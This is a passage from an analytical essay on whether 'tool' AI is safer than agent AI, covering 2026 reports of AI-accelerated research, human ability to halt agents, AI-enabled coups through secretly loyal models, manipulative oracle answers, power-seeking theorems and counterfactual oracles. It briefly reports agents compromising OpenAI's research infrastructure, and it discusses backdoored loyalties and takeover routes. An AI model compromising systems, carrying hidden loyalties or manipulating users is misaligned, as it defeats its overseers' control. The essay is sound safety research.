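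The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details might help other developers go faster. He also read METR's assessment as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

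Staff impressions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse, poorly framed questions. Even accurate answers would measure only individual productivity, and making programmers 12 times as productive doesn't mean the whole company moves 12 times as fast.

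### Whether people can still stop

In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. People could therefore still halt a large part of the work, although they did so only after the damage had occurred.

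Halting work on one model didn't necessarily slow research as a whole. On August 7, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on a model called Astra because of its possible abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A user who wants to stop a tool from improving itself may face the same problem if other tools can continue the work.

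Stopping an AI system also gets harder as fewer people watch it. If someone needs ten minutes to notice a problem and shut down an agent that takes one step per second, the agent will take another 600 steps in that time. If 30,000 agents have the same fault, they will take 18 million. An automatic monitor can react much sooner, but then a program also makes the decision to stop, unless people have specified exactly when it should act.

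### What became of the 2012 prediction

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) called this a relatively concrete prediction and asked how it had turned out. He contrasted it with Yudkowsky's reply that a tool AI would be hard to build and that it wasn't obvious that anyone should or would develop AGI that way.

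When West asked in April 2023, the evidence seemed to favor Karnofsky's position. The best-known AI systems were chatbots that did nothing until someone asked them a question. They could discuss medicine, law and programming, and most people used them without giving them any power to act. This would have surprised someone who had expected general ability to require an agent.

By 2026 the prediction looks much worse, at least inside the leading laboratories. At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the company's public prices. These systems do more than advise, since they edit files and run experiments. Gwern's prediction that users would prefer systems that act has held up better.

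But most of these agents still work on tasks that people give them, much like the executing tools the can-opener commenter described. In that sense of "tool," tools did become the default, though without the approval step that Karnofsky relied on.

Karnofsky's suggestion that people might gradually drop their checks also roughly matches what happened. According to Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session with its internal coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Karnofsky hoped that people would interfere less in this way as the AI proved itself. But the checks were also meant to prevent dangerous actions, and an agent can get better at its task without becoming less likely to do something dangerous.

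### Keeping AI a tool by law

If competition leads firms to gradually drop human approval, a law could require them to keep it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), MIT physicist Max Tegmark makes a broader proposal. He wants the United States and China to develop tool AI as quickly as they like, provided it meets national safety standards, but not to race to build AGI. He thinks somebody will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so both countries would lose if either won the race.

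Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. The definition doesn't require human approval of each step, and his examples include self-driving cars. Like Aguirre's account of autonomy, the definition excludes AGI for now. Tegmark would pause the deployment of AGI until its developers could show they controlled it, much as American law keeps a drug off the market until the regulator approves it. His standards would also cover the development of systems that might escape control.

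Tools are controllable by this definition, so the claim that they are safer than agents is almost automatically true. It is harder to show that a particular system is a tool. The dictator's machine would not be one if nobody could control it, even though she chose its goal. A self-improving tool would have to be checked again after each change, because the new version might not be controllable even if the previous one was.

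Tegmark wants the standards to be quantitative. He mentions that jet engines have to fail less than once in a million hours. That standard would be surprisingly weak for large numbers of agents. With 30,000 running at once, as at Anthropic, one failure per million agent-hours would mean a failure about every 33 hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure, and one that let a system escape human control might be irreversible.

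A common objection is that somebody will build agents even if it is illegal. In the 2012 discussion of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter compared Karnofsky's proposal to asking the world's scientists to work on something less destructive than the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread intense radioactive contamination. But the second commenter thought an agent AI would be easier to build, because it would require only knowledge once computers were powerful enough.

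A government can find the enormous data centres still needed to train today's most advanced models, but it can't easily find everyone who runs a trained model in a loop that acts on its outputs. A law meant to keep AI in an advisory role would therefore have to control who could obtain and run the most capable models, as well as what people did with them.

Other critics question Tegmark's view of the danger. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the main disagreement was over whether losing control of AI would be worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarianism more might accept a risky race to keep an authoritarian country from winning. Another commenter argued that the solution was an agreement, but that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate change had failed badly. Tegmark, however, expects each country to adopt standards for its own protection before working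 with the others on shared rules. This requires governments to believe they couldn't control AGI even if they built it first. A government that thought it could would see the standards as a delay that helped its rivals.

The laboratories' leaders have mostly asked for slower progress rather than a ban on agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with him. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped for a voluntary slowdown and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

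Any such rule would need reliable measurements of how much direction people keep. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. A regulator enforcing human approval would need to know how many actions people approve, how long they spend on each, and how often they refuse. Refusals matter because a reviewer who never refuses may be overseeing a very good AI or may have stopped reading what it proposes.

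## Harm from a tool that does what its user wants

Even if an executing tool always understands its orders, carries them out and stops when told, somebody can order it to do something terrible. *Misuse* is harm that the user intended, and the can-opener commenter's claim that a tool is no safer than the person using it is mostly about misuse.

### Karnofsky's fear of the user

Karnofsky largely agreed with the commenter on this point. In an email to Tallinn in May 2011, a year before he called tools "far more safe" than agents, he described a program that only predicts the results of actions and prints them. He called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more that a human would use it to gain control of the world than that somebody would connect it to a program with a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as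 possible. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people put checks on her.

This is consistent with his 2012 post but limits what the post can establish. The pause between plan and act gives the user a chance to catch a mistake or a deception, but it doesn't stop a user who reads a plan for mass murder and approves it.

Karnofsky also thought that such a user wouldn't need self-modification. The owner of a powerful tool could ask it to design superweapons, and even a week's lead over everyone else might give them an insurmountable advantage. "The first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins," he wrote, "with or without self-modification." If he was right, the can-opener commenter could have shown that a tool can be catastrophic without assuming unlimited self-modification. Self-modification still makes misuse easier,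 because a user whose tool isn't yet good enough can order it to improve.

### What still limits the dictator

People in the 2012 thread disagreed about whether the dictator's human limits would still matter once she had a brilliant tool. The answer depends on which kind of tool it is:

| Limit on the dictator | With an advising tool | With an executing tool |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks slowly | The tool makes the plans, but she has to read them and give the orders | After the first order, the tool can work at its own speed |
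| Somebody can kill her | The tool designs her security, but people have to guard her | Machines can guard her |
| She will grow old | Doctors have to test and provide any treatment it suggests | The tool can run the laboratory, though the biology may still defeat it |
| Her victims can see what is happening | Anyone who helps her can warn them | Fewer people know, but weapons factories still take time to build and are hard to hide |
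| She needs helpers | She needs fewer advisers but just as many soldiers | She needs fewer people of every kind |
| Somebody can take the tool away | Yes | Yes, unless she orders it to prevent this |

The need for helpers is the most important limit on the harm a user can do, because several of the other limits depend on it. Guards can turn on her, engineers can leak the plan, and soldiers can refuse to fire. An advising tool could weaken this limit by suggesting whom to bribe and which officers to keep apart, but she would still need helpers. An executing tool could remove that need if it had enough machines to control.

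Killing the dictator might not end the danger either. The tool's task ends with her death if she ordered it to keep *her* in power, but if she ordered it to keep her party in power forever, it may carry on with nobody left who can change the order. It's then hard to see any practical difference between the tool and an agent AI with the same goal.

### How AI could remove the need for helpers

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about this loss of human helpers. Davidson explained the reasoning in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), beginning with how coups work without AI.

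He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone expect them to win. They capture a radio station, occupy some important buildings and announce that the senior generals support them. An officer who dislikes the coup sees nobody resisting and keeps quiet, and his silence makes the announcement more believable to the next officer. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government.

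But the winners still have to run the country. Davidson mentioned a case in Ghana in which dissatisfaction with a military government became so widespread that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The modern argument is that AI could remove this check:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs many people to work as soldiers, police and officials.
2. These people can refuse, so the ruler has to find justifications they will accept and avoid orders they won't follow.
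3. Sufficiently capable AI, including military robots, could do their work.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it obey one person. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal, under current American law, to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.
5. The ruler could then do things that human helpers would have refused to do.

Step 3 is the least certain, and a tool that only gives advice can't satisfy it. Even an army of robots needs fuel, spare parts and repairs, and the people who supply them could stop. But if Singh is right about coups, the replacement doesn't have to be complete. Davidson suggested that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of the AI forces if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

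Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup:

- *Singular loyalty*: a leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone.
- *Secret loyalty*: somebody who helps build an AI system trains it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone.
- *Exclusive access*: a small group has AI that is much better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything its opponents can use.

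Exclusive access to a tool that only gives advice could be enough to cause harm, since good advice is useful in a political struggle. Self-modification matters most for secret loyalty. If AI systems design their own successors, someone who inserts a loyalty once might never have to do it again. The subliminal-learning experiment with owls suggests that the loyalty could also be hard to find in the training data.

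Self-improvement could also make exclusive access last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. With exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. Suppose one country's output after $t$ years is $10/(10-t)$, and a rival follows the same curve a year later. The leader begins with 1.1 times the rival's output. After nine years it has twice as much, and after 9.9 years it has eleven times as much. Real growth would run into some limit before then, and the rival might steal the leader's technology.

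A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, applies the argument to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The post argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt important infrastructure at a critical moment. This seems right for sabotage. The post also says that Mythos makes the hacking of a country's autonomous weapons by plotters feel like a near-term threat, but this route requires the country to have deployed many such weapons.

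A small group may not need a coup to escape these checks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour, people can lose influence over the economy and the state even if nobody seizes power suddenly. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. The argument also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The five steps explain why one of those means, refusal by soldiers and officials, would fail, but not why courts, elections, foreign governments and rival companies would all fail before the machines were ready.

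### Remedies that limit obedience

*AI-enabled coups* proposes remedies that include training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and protecting them against tampering. It also proposes that developers disclose what their systems can do and share access to the most powerful ones among several independent groups.

A tool can be safer than its user if it refuses harmful requests, such as help with a coup. The can-opener commenter's argument assumed that a tool does whatever its user directs, and these remedies make that assumption false. The system can still be a tool AI because all its goals come from its user, even though it rejects some goals.

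Self-modification complicates this because the dictator could order her tool to remove its own refusals, or to build a successor without them. The tool therefore has to refuse those orders as well as orders to attack somebody. Its refusals also have to allow some kinds of action, because if the 90% of AI forces in Davidson's example refuse to take sides, they break no law but the other 10% win.

In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter wanted developers to rely on good values in the AI and never to train a "helpful-only" model, one that doesn't refuse requests. Someone replied that this was plausible, and suggested that developers could make helpful-only models for particular tests and then delete them. Another commenter objected that nobody could correct an AI with fixed values if those values turned out to be terrible.

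Both commenters have a point. If one person can redirect a tool, that person or a hacker impersonating them can misuse it, but a tool that nobody can redirect is hardly a tool. One compromise is to require agreement from several people who don't all answer to the same boss before anyone changes what the tool will refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, warns that those in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

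Restricting access to a model can protect against ordinary criminals and still increase the power of whoever controls it. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. The post about Mythos describes this as a useful precedent, but points out that one private company was deciding who could defend themselves.

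### A bad user compared with a misaligned agent

An agent AI is *misaligned* if its final goal conflicts with what people want. Even if an obedient tool and a misaligned agent could both take over the world, we can't say the tool is as dangerous without comparing how likely each takeover is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it.

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argues that a malicious user is a much smaller problem than an AI nobody can control. Alexander was responding to the founding of OpenAI, whose leaders wanted to make AI widely available so that no single person or company could dominate. Asked what to do if "Dr. Evil" used a superintelligent AI, he answered "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because he thought that anybody having usable control over the first superintelligence would be more than we have any right to expect. He considered even rule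 by a large corporation far less serious than the probable destruction of the human race.

Alexander also expected the government to notice and stop a company that was becoming too powerful. This is less reassuring if the user is the head of the government. Alexander made an exception for an AI that very quickly becomes stronger than the American military while remaining well behaved. In that case, he thought, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil and shouldn't give him the research. The can-opener commenter's argument describes such an AI, since its tool is perfectly obedient and improves rapidly.

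One objection to Alexander's ranking is that a tyranny might never end. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that moral progress stops when power becomes permanently entrenched. The abolition of slavery and votes for women both required people to change who held power, and a regime with perfect surveillance and automated enforcement might have prevented either. Extinction is certainly permanent, while past tyrannies have ended through the ruler's death, revolt, defection or defeat in war. The more of these endings a tool can prevent, the weaker the argument that tyranny is reversible.

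Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans, though he calls this a rough research note and isn't confident in it. He first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI only for behaving well, and he finds current models kinder and more honest than most people.

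If values vary more widely among AI systems than among people, the AIs that seize power might be worse than the humans who do, even if the average AI is better than the average human. Davidson doubts that this settles the matter. Training that failed to make an AI accept human control might still have given it fairly decent goals. A human who took over would probably be self-obsessed and ruthless, and humans are more likely than AIs to be cruel out of sadism or revenge. Davidson concedes that a secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat people, and that future AI systems, trained mostly to finish tasks, may turn out less kind than today's.

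In the LessWrong replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argued that trained systems often acquire goals quite different from the intended ones, and that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction because almost no competent human wants that. Another answered that we have never seen what a ruler would do if he needed nobody. This commenter said that Hitler protected his inner circle but depended on its cooperation, and that he might have killed nearly everyone if he'd had AI to replace people. The first commenter replied that most human desires involve other people, even if only the desire to see them cower, and that the world can still get better as long as some people survive.

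The last point is a good reason to think that extinction is usually worse. It is weaker if the ruler can prevent change indefinitely, and it may fail if the ruler inflicts extreme suffering, which one participant thought could be worse than extinction. Which outcome is worse therefore depends on the tyrant and the misaligned agent we imagine. Alexander seems overconfident, but so would anyone who claimed that the human would be worse in general.

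A dictator who wants to rule forever also has to keep her tool obedient forever. That is difficult if she keeps modifying it, because each change carries a risk that it will stop obeying her, and even small risks add up. She could stop once she has won, provided no rival is still improving their own tool. If she doesn't stop, an AI that nobody controls may replace her, and her subjects would hardly be better off.

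Many people have wanted absolute power, and some have nearly gained it over a large country, but there has not yet been a superintelligent agent. We can therefore be more confident that bad users exist than that a given agent would be misaligned, but that doesn't tell us which danger is more likely. The tool's user is also more likely to want power than a randomly chosen person, because people who want power will try harder to get control of the tool.

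The two dangers also affect each other. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant supposed that a human takeover was a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and pointed out that a coup might then be good news if it prevented an AI takeover. If an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, the expected loss is 20% of that value. A coup that destroyed 10% of the value and removed the risk would be an improvement.

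According to one reply, the coup would probably replace futures in which an AI takeover was already unlikely. A plotter succeeds only if the AI hands over the power it has seized, which suggests that the AI was obedient. If the chance of an AI takeover had been 2% in those futures, the coup would raise the expected loss from 2% to 10%. According to a different reply, this isn't convincing, because a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place for as long as it found one useful. The plotter would also have to hide the AI's loyalties from auditors and rely on plans that nobody else had checked, which increases the risk of harm that even the plotter didn't want.

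The same measures usually reduce both dangers. Audits and better security make it harder for either someone plotting a takeover or a misaligned AI to corrupt the next generation of systems. One participant guessed that a single national AI project would be an exception, reducing the risk of misalignment but making a human takeover easier.

### One goal or many users

An agent AI with one final goal gives us one chance to be unlucky. If the goal is harmless, a million copies of the agent have the same harmless goal. A widely available tool takes a goal from everyone who uses it, including the worst person among them. If each of $n$ users independently has a probability $q$ of ordering a massacre, the probability that at least one does is

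$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the probability of at least one such order is about 0.1% with a thousand users. With ten million users, it is almost certain, and we should expect about ten such orders.

Other users can use their own AIs against someone who does harm with one. In an interview quoted in *Should AI Be Open?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as people collectively restrain bad actors now. Scott Alexander replied in the essay that if AI is hard to control, publishing it lets the most careless person in the world determine how fast AI research moves.

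Altman's argument works better against a coup than against a massacre. A would-be dictator has to overpower everyone else, which is harder if they have the same tool. Somebody who wants to release a deadly virus has to succeed only once. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of ten attempts, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds.

Giving the tool to only a few people makes a massacre by one of its users less likely, but it also gives those few the exclusive access that a coup requires. Wide access prevents a coup only if other people get the tool in time. Karnofsky thought a single day's lead could be decisive. If he was right, giving everyone else the same tool the following week would make little difference.

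## Harm from a tool that nobody directed to do harm

A well-meaning user could also cause a catastrophe by asking a powerful tool for something harmless. *Misdirection* is harm that the user did not intend, caused by a tool working on the user's request. It could make a tool much less safe than the person using it, which goes further than the can-opener commenter's claim that a tool is no safer than its user. If a kind doctor could accidentally wipe out a city with a tool, we can infer little about the tool's danger from her kindness.

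A tool can do harm that nobody directed it to do, even if it has no goal of its own. It only has to search many possible answers for the highest-scoring one, using a score that leaves out something the user cares about.

### The answer that kills the patient

A commenter in the 2012 thread gave an example that Yudkowsky simplified in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he can't get rid of it, that he will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then kills himself, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease at no cost.

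The commenter imagined builders who scored answers on correctness and cheapness and assumed that a program that only answers questions is automatically safe. Another participant objected that if the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease, the tool was wrong to tell him he couldn't get rid of it. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the example still works if the tool says only that he will die soon.

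Yudkowsky argued that a different score would go wrong in a different way:

| What the score rewards | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs in the user's mind | A grim prediction comes true because the user reads it |
| A good outcome | A false statement leads the user to bring that outcome about |
| The user's happiness | The answer persuades the user to take drugs |

He didn't claim that any of these failures was certain. In each, the score depends on what happens after the user reads the answer, so the answer works like an action.

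Karnofsky's code doesn't settle whether this can happen. In the discussion of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader pointed out that his prediction function could mean two things. It could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the computer outputs it. We can write the two scores as

$$V_{\text{plan}}(a)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{carry out } a)]\qquad V_{\text{report}}(r)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{show } r)]$$

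Here $U$ measures what the user asked for, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, and "do" means we suppose that somebody takes that step, whatever the reason.

Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible, and the tool could give them any of these reports (the numbers are invented):

| Report | Cured, if they follow it | Share who follow it | Cured overall |
|---|---|---|---|
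| A gruelling treatment, described accurately | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| A gentle treatment, described accurately | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| The gruelling treatment, described as painless | 90% | 80% | 72% |

When a tool scores plans, it picks the gruelling treatment, and a separate step then describes that treatment accurately. If the tool scores reports instead, it picks the false description, even though its only goal is the doctor's, which is a good one.

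One participant in the thread expected tools to keep these steps apart, so that nothing in the program would optimise the presentation. Somebody would have to program the manipulative behaviour on purpose. This supports Karnofsky's argument that his tool would have no reason to trick its user. However, in the table, ignoring how patients react cures 27% of them, while an honest alternative would cure 47.5%. A doctor who notices this will want a tool that accounts for what patients will tolerate, which requires predicting their reactions.

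### Plans that people cannot check

Karnofsky's main safeguard was that a person reads the plan before anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky replied that the person often couldn't judge the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. If a tool predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as expected.

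People can't test a plan to reorganise a country's economy the way a laboratory could test the protein in a dish, and by the time they see the results, they may be unable to undo the changes.

The user also can't work out what a plan contains from the goal alone. Yudkowsky pointed out that a tool facing a hard problem will find a good plan that its search method can easily generate, rather than the best possible plan. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, researchers needed decades to write a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and it still doesn't always find the shortest solution. The search method therefore gives a plan some features that the user never asked for.

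Some readers of *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong's reply to Karnofsky, thought this made tools sound more mysterious than they are. One commented that many AI systems stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and suggested that simpler AIs could monitor more complex ones. Another said that the programmers of spam filters understand why the method works even if they can't interpret every number in it. Someone replied that most of the alternatives were already harder to interpret than spam filters. Today's large language models are even harder to interpret, although people can inspect the reasoning they write out.

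An imperfect check can also fail through repetition. Suppose a tool ranks 10,000 plans, and the top 100 are all harmful because they save money on something the score leaves out. The user recognises a harmful plan 95% of the time. If she looks only at the top plan, she will probably reject it. But if she keeps asking for the next plan until she sees one she likes, the chance that she accepts a harmful one before reaching the first safe one is

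$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

This assumes that her mistakes are independent, but not that the tool deceives her. She would do better to treat the first few rejections as evidence that the score is wrong, and correct the score before asking again.

### When the summary becomes the goal

In Armstrong's example, people ask an AI to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone, while a tool would list that plan alongside one that cures all diseases, and people would choose the cure. Armstrong expected a real list to be much worse. It might begin with many ways of killing everyone, continue with many ways of lobotomising them, and never reach a plan that anyone would want. He still thought the list would be valuable, because people could use it to correct the tool's understanding of their request.

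He worried mainly that the plans wouldn't be labeled so clearly. A real plan would consist of steps like running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. Nobody could see from these steps that the plan ends in a massacre. The user would therefore depend on the tool's summary, and somebody would have to define what makes a summary good.

Suppose the rule for summaries is that people in the future will agree that the summary was good. A plan that kills everyone under the title "cure all humans" might satisfy this rule, depending on how the program defines agreement. So might a plan to turn the tool into an agent that rewires people's minds until they agree. If the rule doesn't mention people's reactions, the top plan may sacrifice anything the rule omits, such as human autonomy. Armstrong concluded that the rule for summaries takes the place of the Friendly utility function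 that the Singularity Institute wanted to give an agent. If so, designing Karnofsky's tool involves the same hard problem as designing a Friendly agent.

People can't choose the best summary just by comparing several, because they don't know the material being summarized. They could train the tool on small problems whose answers they know, and spot-check some of the large ones. Armstrong thought this was better than releasing an agent, but not much of a security measure.

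Armstrong also argued that a tool would favour plans that people can't refuse, can't stop once they have started, or don't want to stop until it is too late. A plan for people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then everyone else in turn would rank low, because people would become suspicious after two murders and stop. The plans that rank high would also tend to bring people back to the tool for more advice, since almost any plan goes better with a superintelligent supervisor. Armstrong judged a tool to be only slightly safer than a free agent.

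One commenter objected, much as Karnofsky had, that a tool only reports which plans have the highest score, P. Another replied that this depends on what P measures, because if P includes how people respond to seeing a plan, the effects of showing the plan count towards its score. Their example was a tool that advises a town on building a bridge. If the tool scores each plan as though the town will complete it, a seductive plan has no advantage over a dull one, but the tool may recommend a bridge that the town abandons halfway across the river. If the tool includes the chance that the town will finish, plans that people stick to score higher, whatever their reasons for sticking to them.

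Armstrong's argument is therefore much weaker against a tool that doesn't score people's reactions. Another commenter observed that counting reactions could make plans more reasonable, since people would refuse a plan to kill everyone. But this removes only the plans that look bad. In the earlier example, the user's check would miss about five of the 100 harmful plans. If the tool can predict which five, and ranks plans by how much they will achieve in practice, one of them will come first. The harmful plans she sees would then be ones her check misses, even though it catches 95% of harmful plans overall.

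Another way to prevent manipulation is to keep the tool ignorant of people. A commenter proposed a program that receives only some axioms and a mathematical statement to prove or disprove, works in an isolated computing environment, and returns to its initial state after every problem. It couldn't include its users in its plans because it wouldn't know they existed. Someone pointed out in reply that such a program wouldn't do much outside mathematics, and that it would become more dangerous as people taught it about the Earth and human beings. A tool that cures diseases, for example, has to know a great deal about human beings.

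### Why a tool that accepts any goal may favour power

A tool needs money and a laboratory to cure a disease, and it would need them for many other goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general result about why many different goals lead to acquiring such resources.

They describe a decision-maker as a function $f$ that takes a setting $\theta$ and gives the probability of ending up in each set of outcomes. For a tool, the setting is the user's request. The decision-maker is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. A rearrangement might swap the values that the setting places on two outcomes. The decision-maker is *n-retargetable* if $n$ rearrangements do this, all of them give permissible settings, and no two of the resulting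 settings are the same.

The *orbit* of a setting is everything we can get by rearranging it. The theorem says that if $f$ is n-retargetable from $A$ to $B$, then in every orbit

$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(A\mid\theta')>f(B\mid\theta')\}$$

where # counts settings. The proof is a counting argument. Each setting that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two settings share a partner.

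Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose one of these three outcomes is worth 10, another 5 and the last 0. Death is worth the most in two of the six ways to assign these values, and a piece of fruit is worth the most in the other four. A player who picks the best outcome therefore survives in four cases and dies in two, a ratio of 2 to 1. If there were 99 possible outcomes for a player who survives, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

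In their terms, staying alive is *power-seeking* because it leads to states from which an agent could do well at a wide range of goals. The result also holds for decision-makers that aren't optimal, including one that picks an outcome at random, but not for one that always makes the same choice.

It also holds for some learning systems, if they are competent enough. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, no matter which items earn it points. A better algorithm that can reach a sword in another room will leave if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, and stay if the key is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable.

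This matters for tools because people build general tools so that users can retarget them. Suppose the hospital's executing tool can end in only one state if the staff switch it off, and in 99 others if they don't. Being switched off will then be the best outcome in only one in 100 of the ways to arrange the values across these states. That proportion stays the same even if the staff asked for a cure out of kindness.

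However, the theorem counts rearrangements, and people don't choose requests by shuffling values among outcomes. A developer could give every request a high value for stopping on command, and it wouldn't matter that most rearranged requests lack this feature. The theorem also doesn't distinguish harmless power from dangerous power, since avoiding a ghost counts as seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

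They also consider a system less worrying if changing its setting changes only its immediate actions, not the final outcomes it brings about. An advising tool can still lead to power-seeking, even though it seems to fit this description because a new request changes only what appears on the screen. If the request ranks plans by their final outcomes, those plans may involve acquiring power, and a user who follows them carries out the power-seeking in the tool's place.

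### Answers that earn nothing from their readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that has no incentive to influence whoever reads its answer. The *counterfactual oracle* predicts a quantity $F$, such as a company's profit, in this way:

1. The oracle gives an answer, $o$.
2. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to learn the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
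3. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score for an honest estimate. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the average value of $F$ in a world where nobody does.

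Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

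The network's error fell to zero when the answers stayed hidden, but not when they were public. The oracle is therefore less accurate about the actual world, but has no reason to steer it. This is often worthwhile. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that turn out false because we acted on them. For example, a hospital asking how many patients will catch an infection next year wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

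The design removes the incentive behind the fatal answer in the disease example, although an honest forecast could still drive a patient to despair. It also restricts what people can ask. To find out whether a treatment works, they have to give it to somebody during an erasure, without having read the oracle's answer. If they respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle may base its answer on how they will react to the second's answer. The automatic scoring system also has to be safe from manipulation.

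Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a list of answers that people already consider safe. A hospital might list 32 approved treatments, so each answer would carry at most five bits of information. Two such oracles could together choose from 1,024 answers by each giving half of an answer, but the halves might combine into a dangerous message if nobody could check one before asking for the other. The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a harmful message over its answers to many questions.

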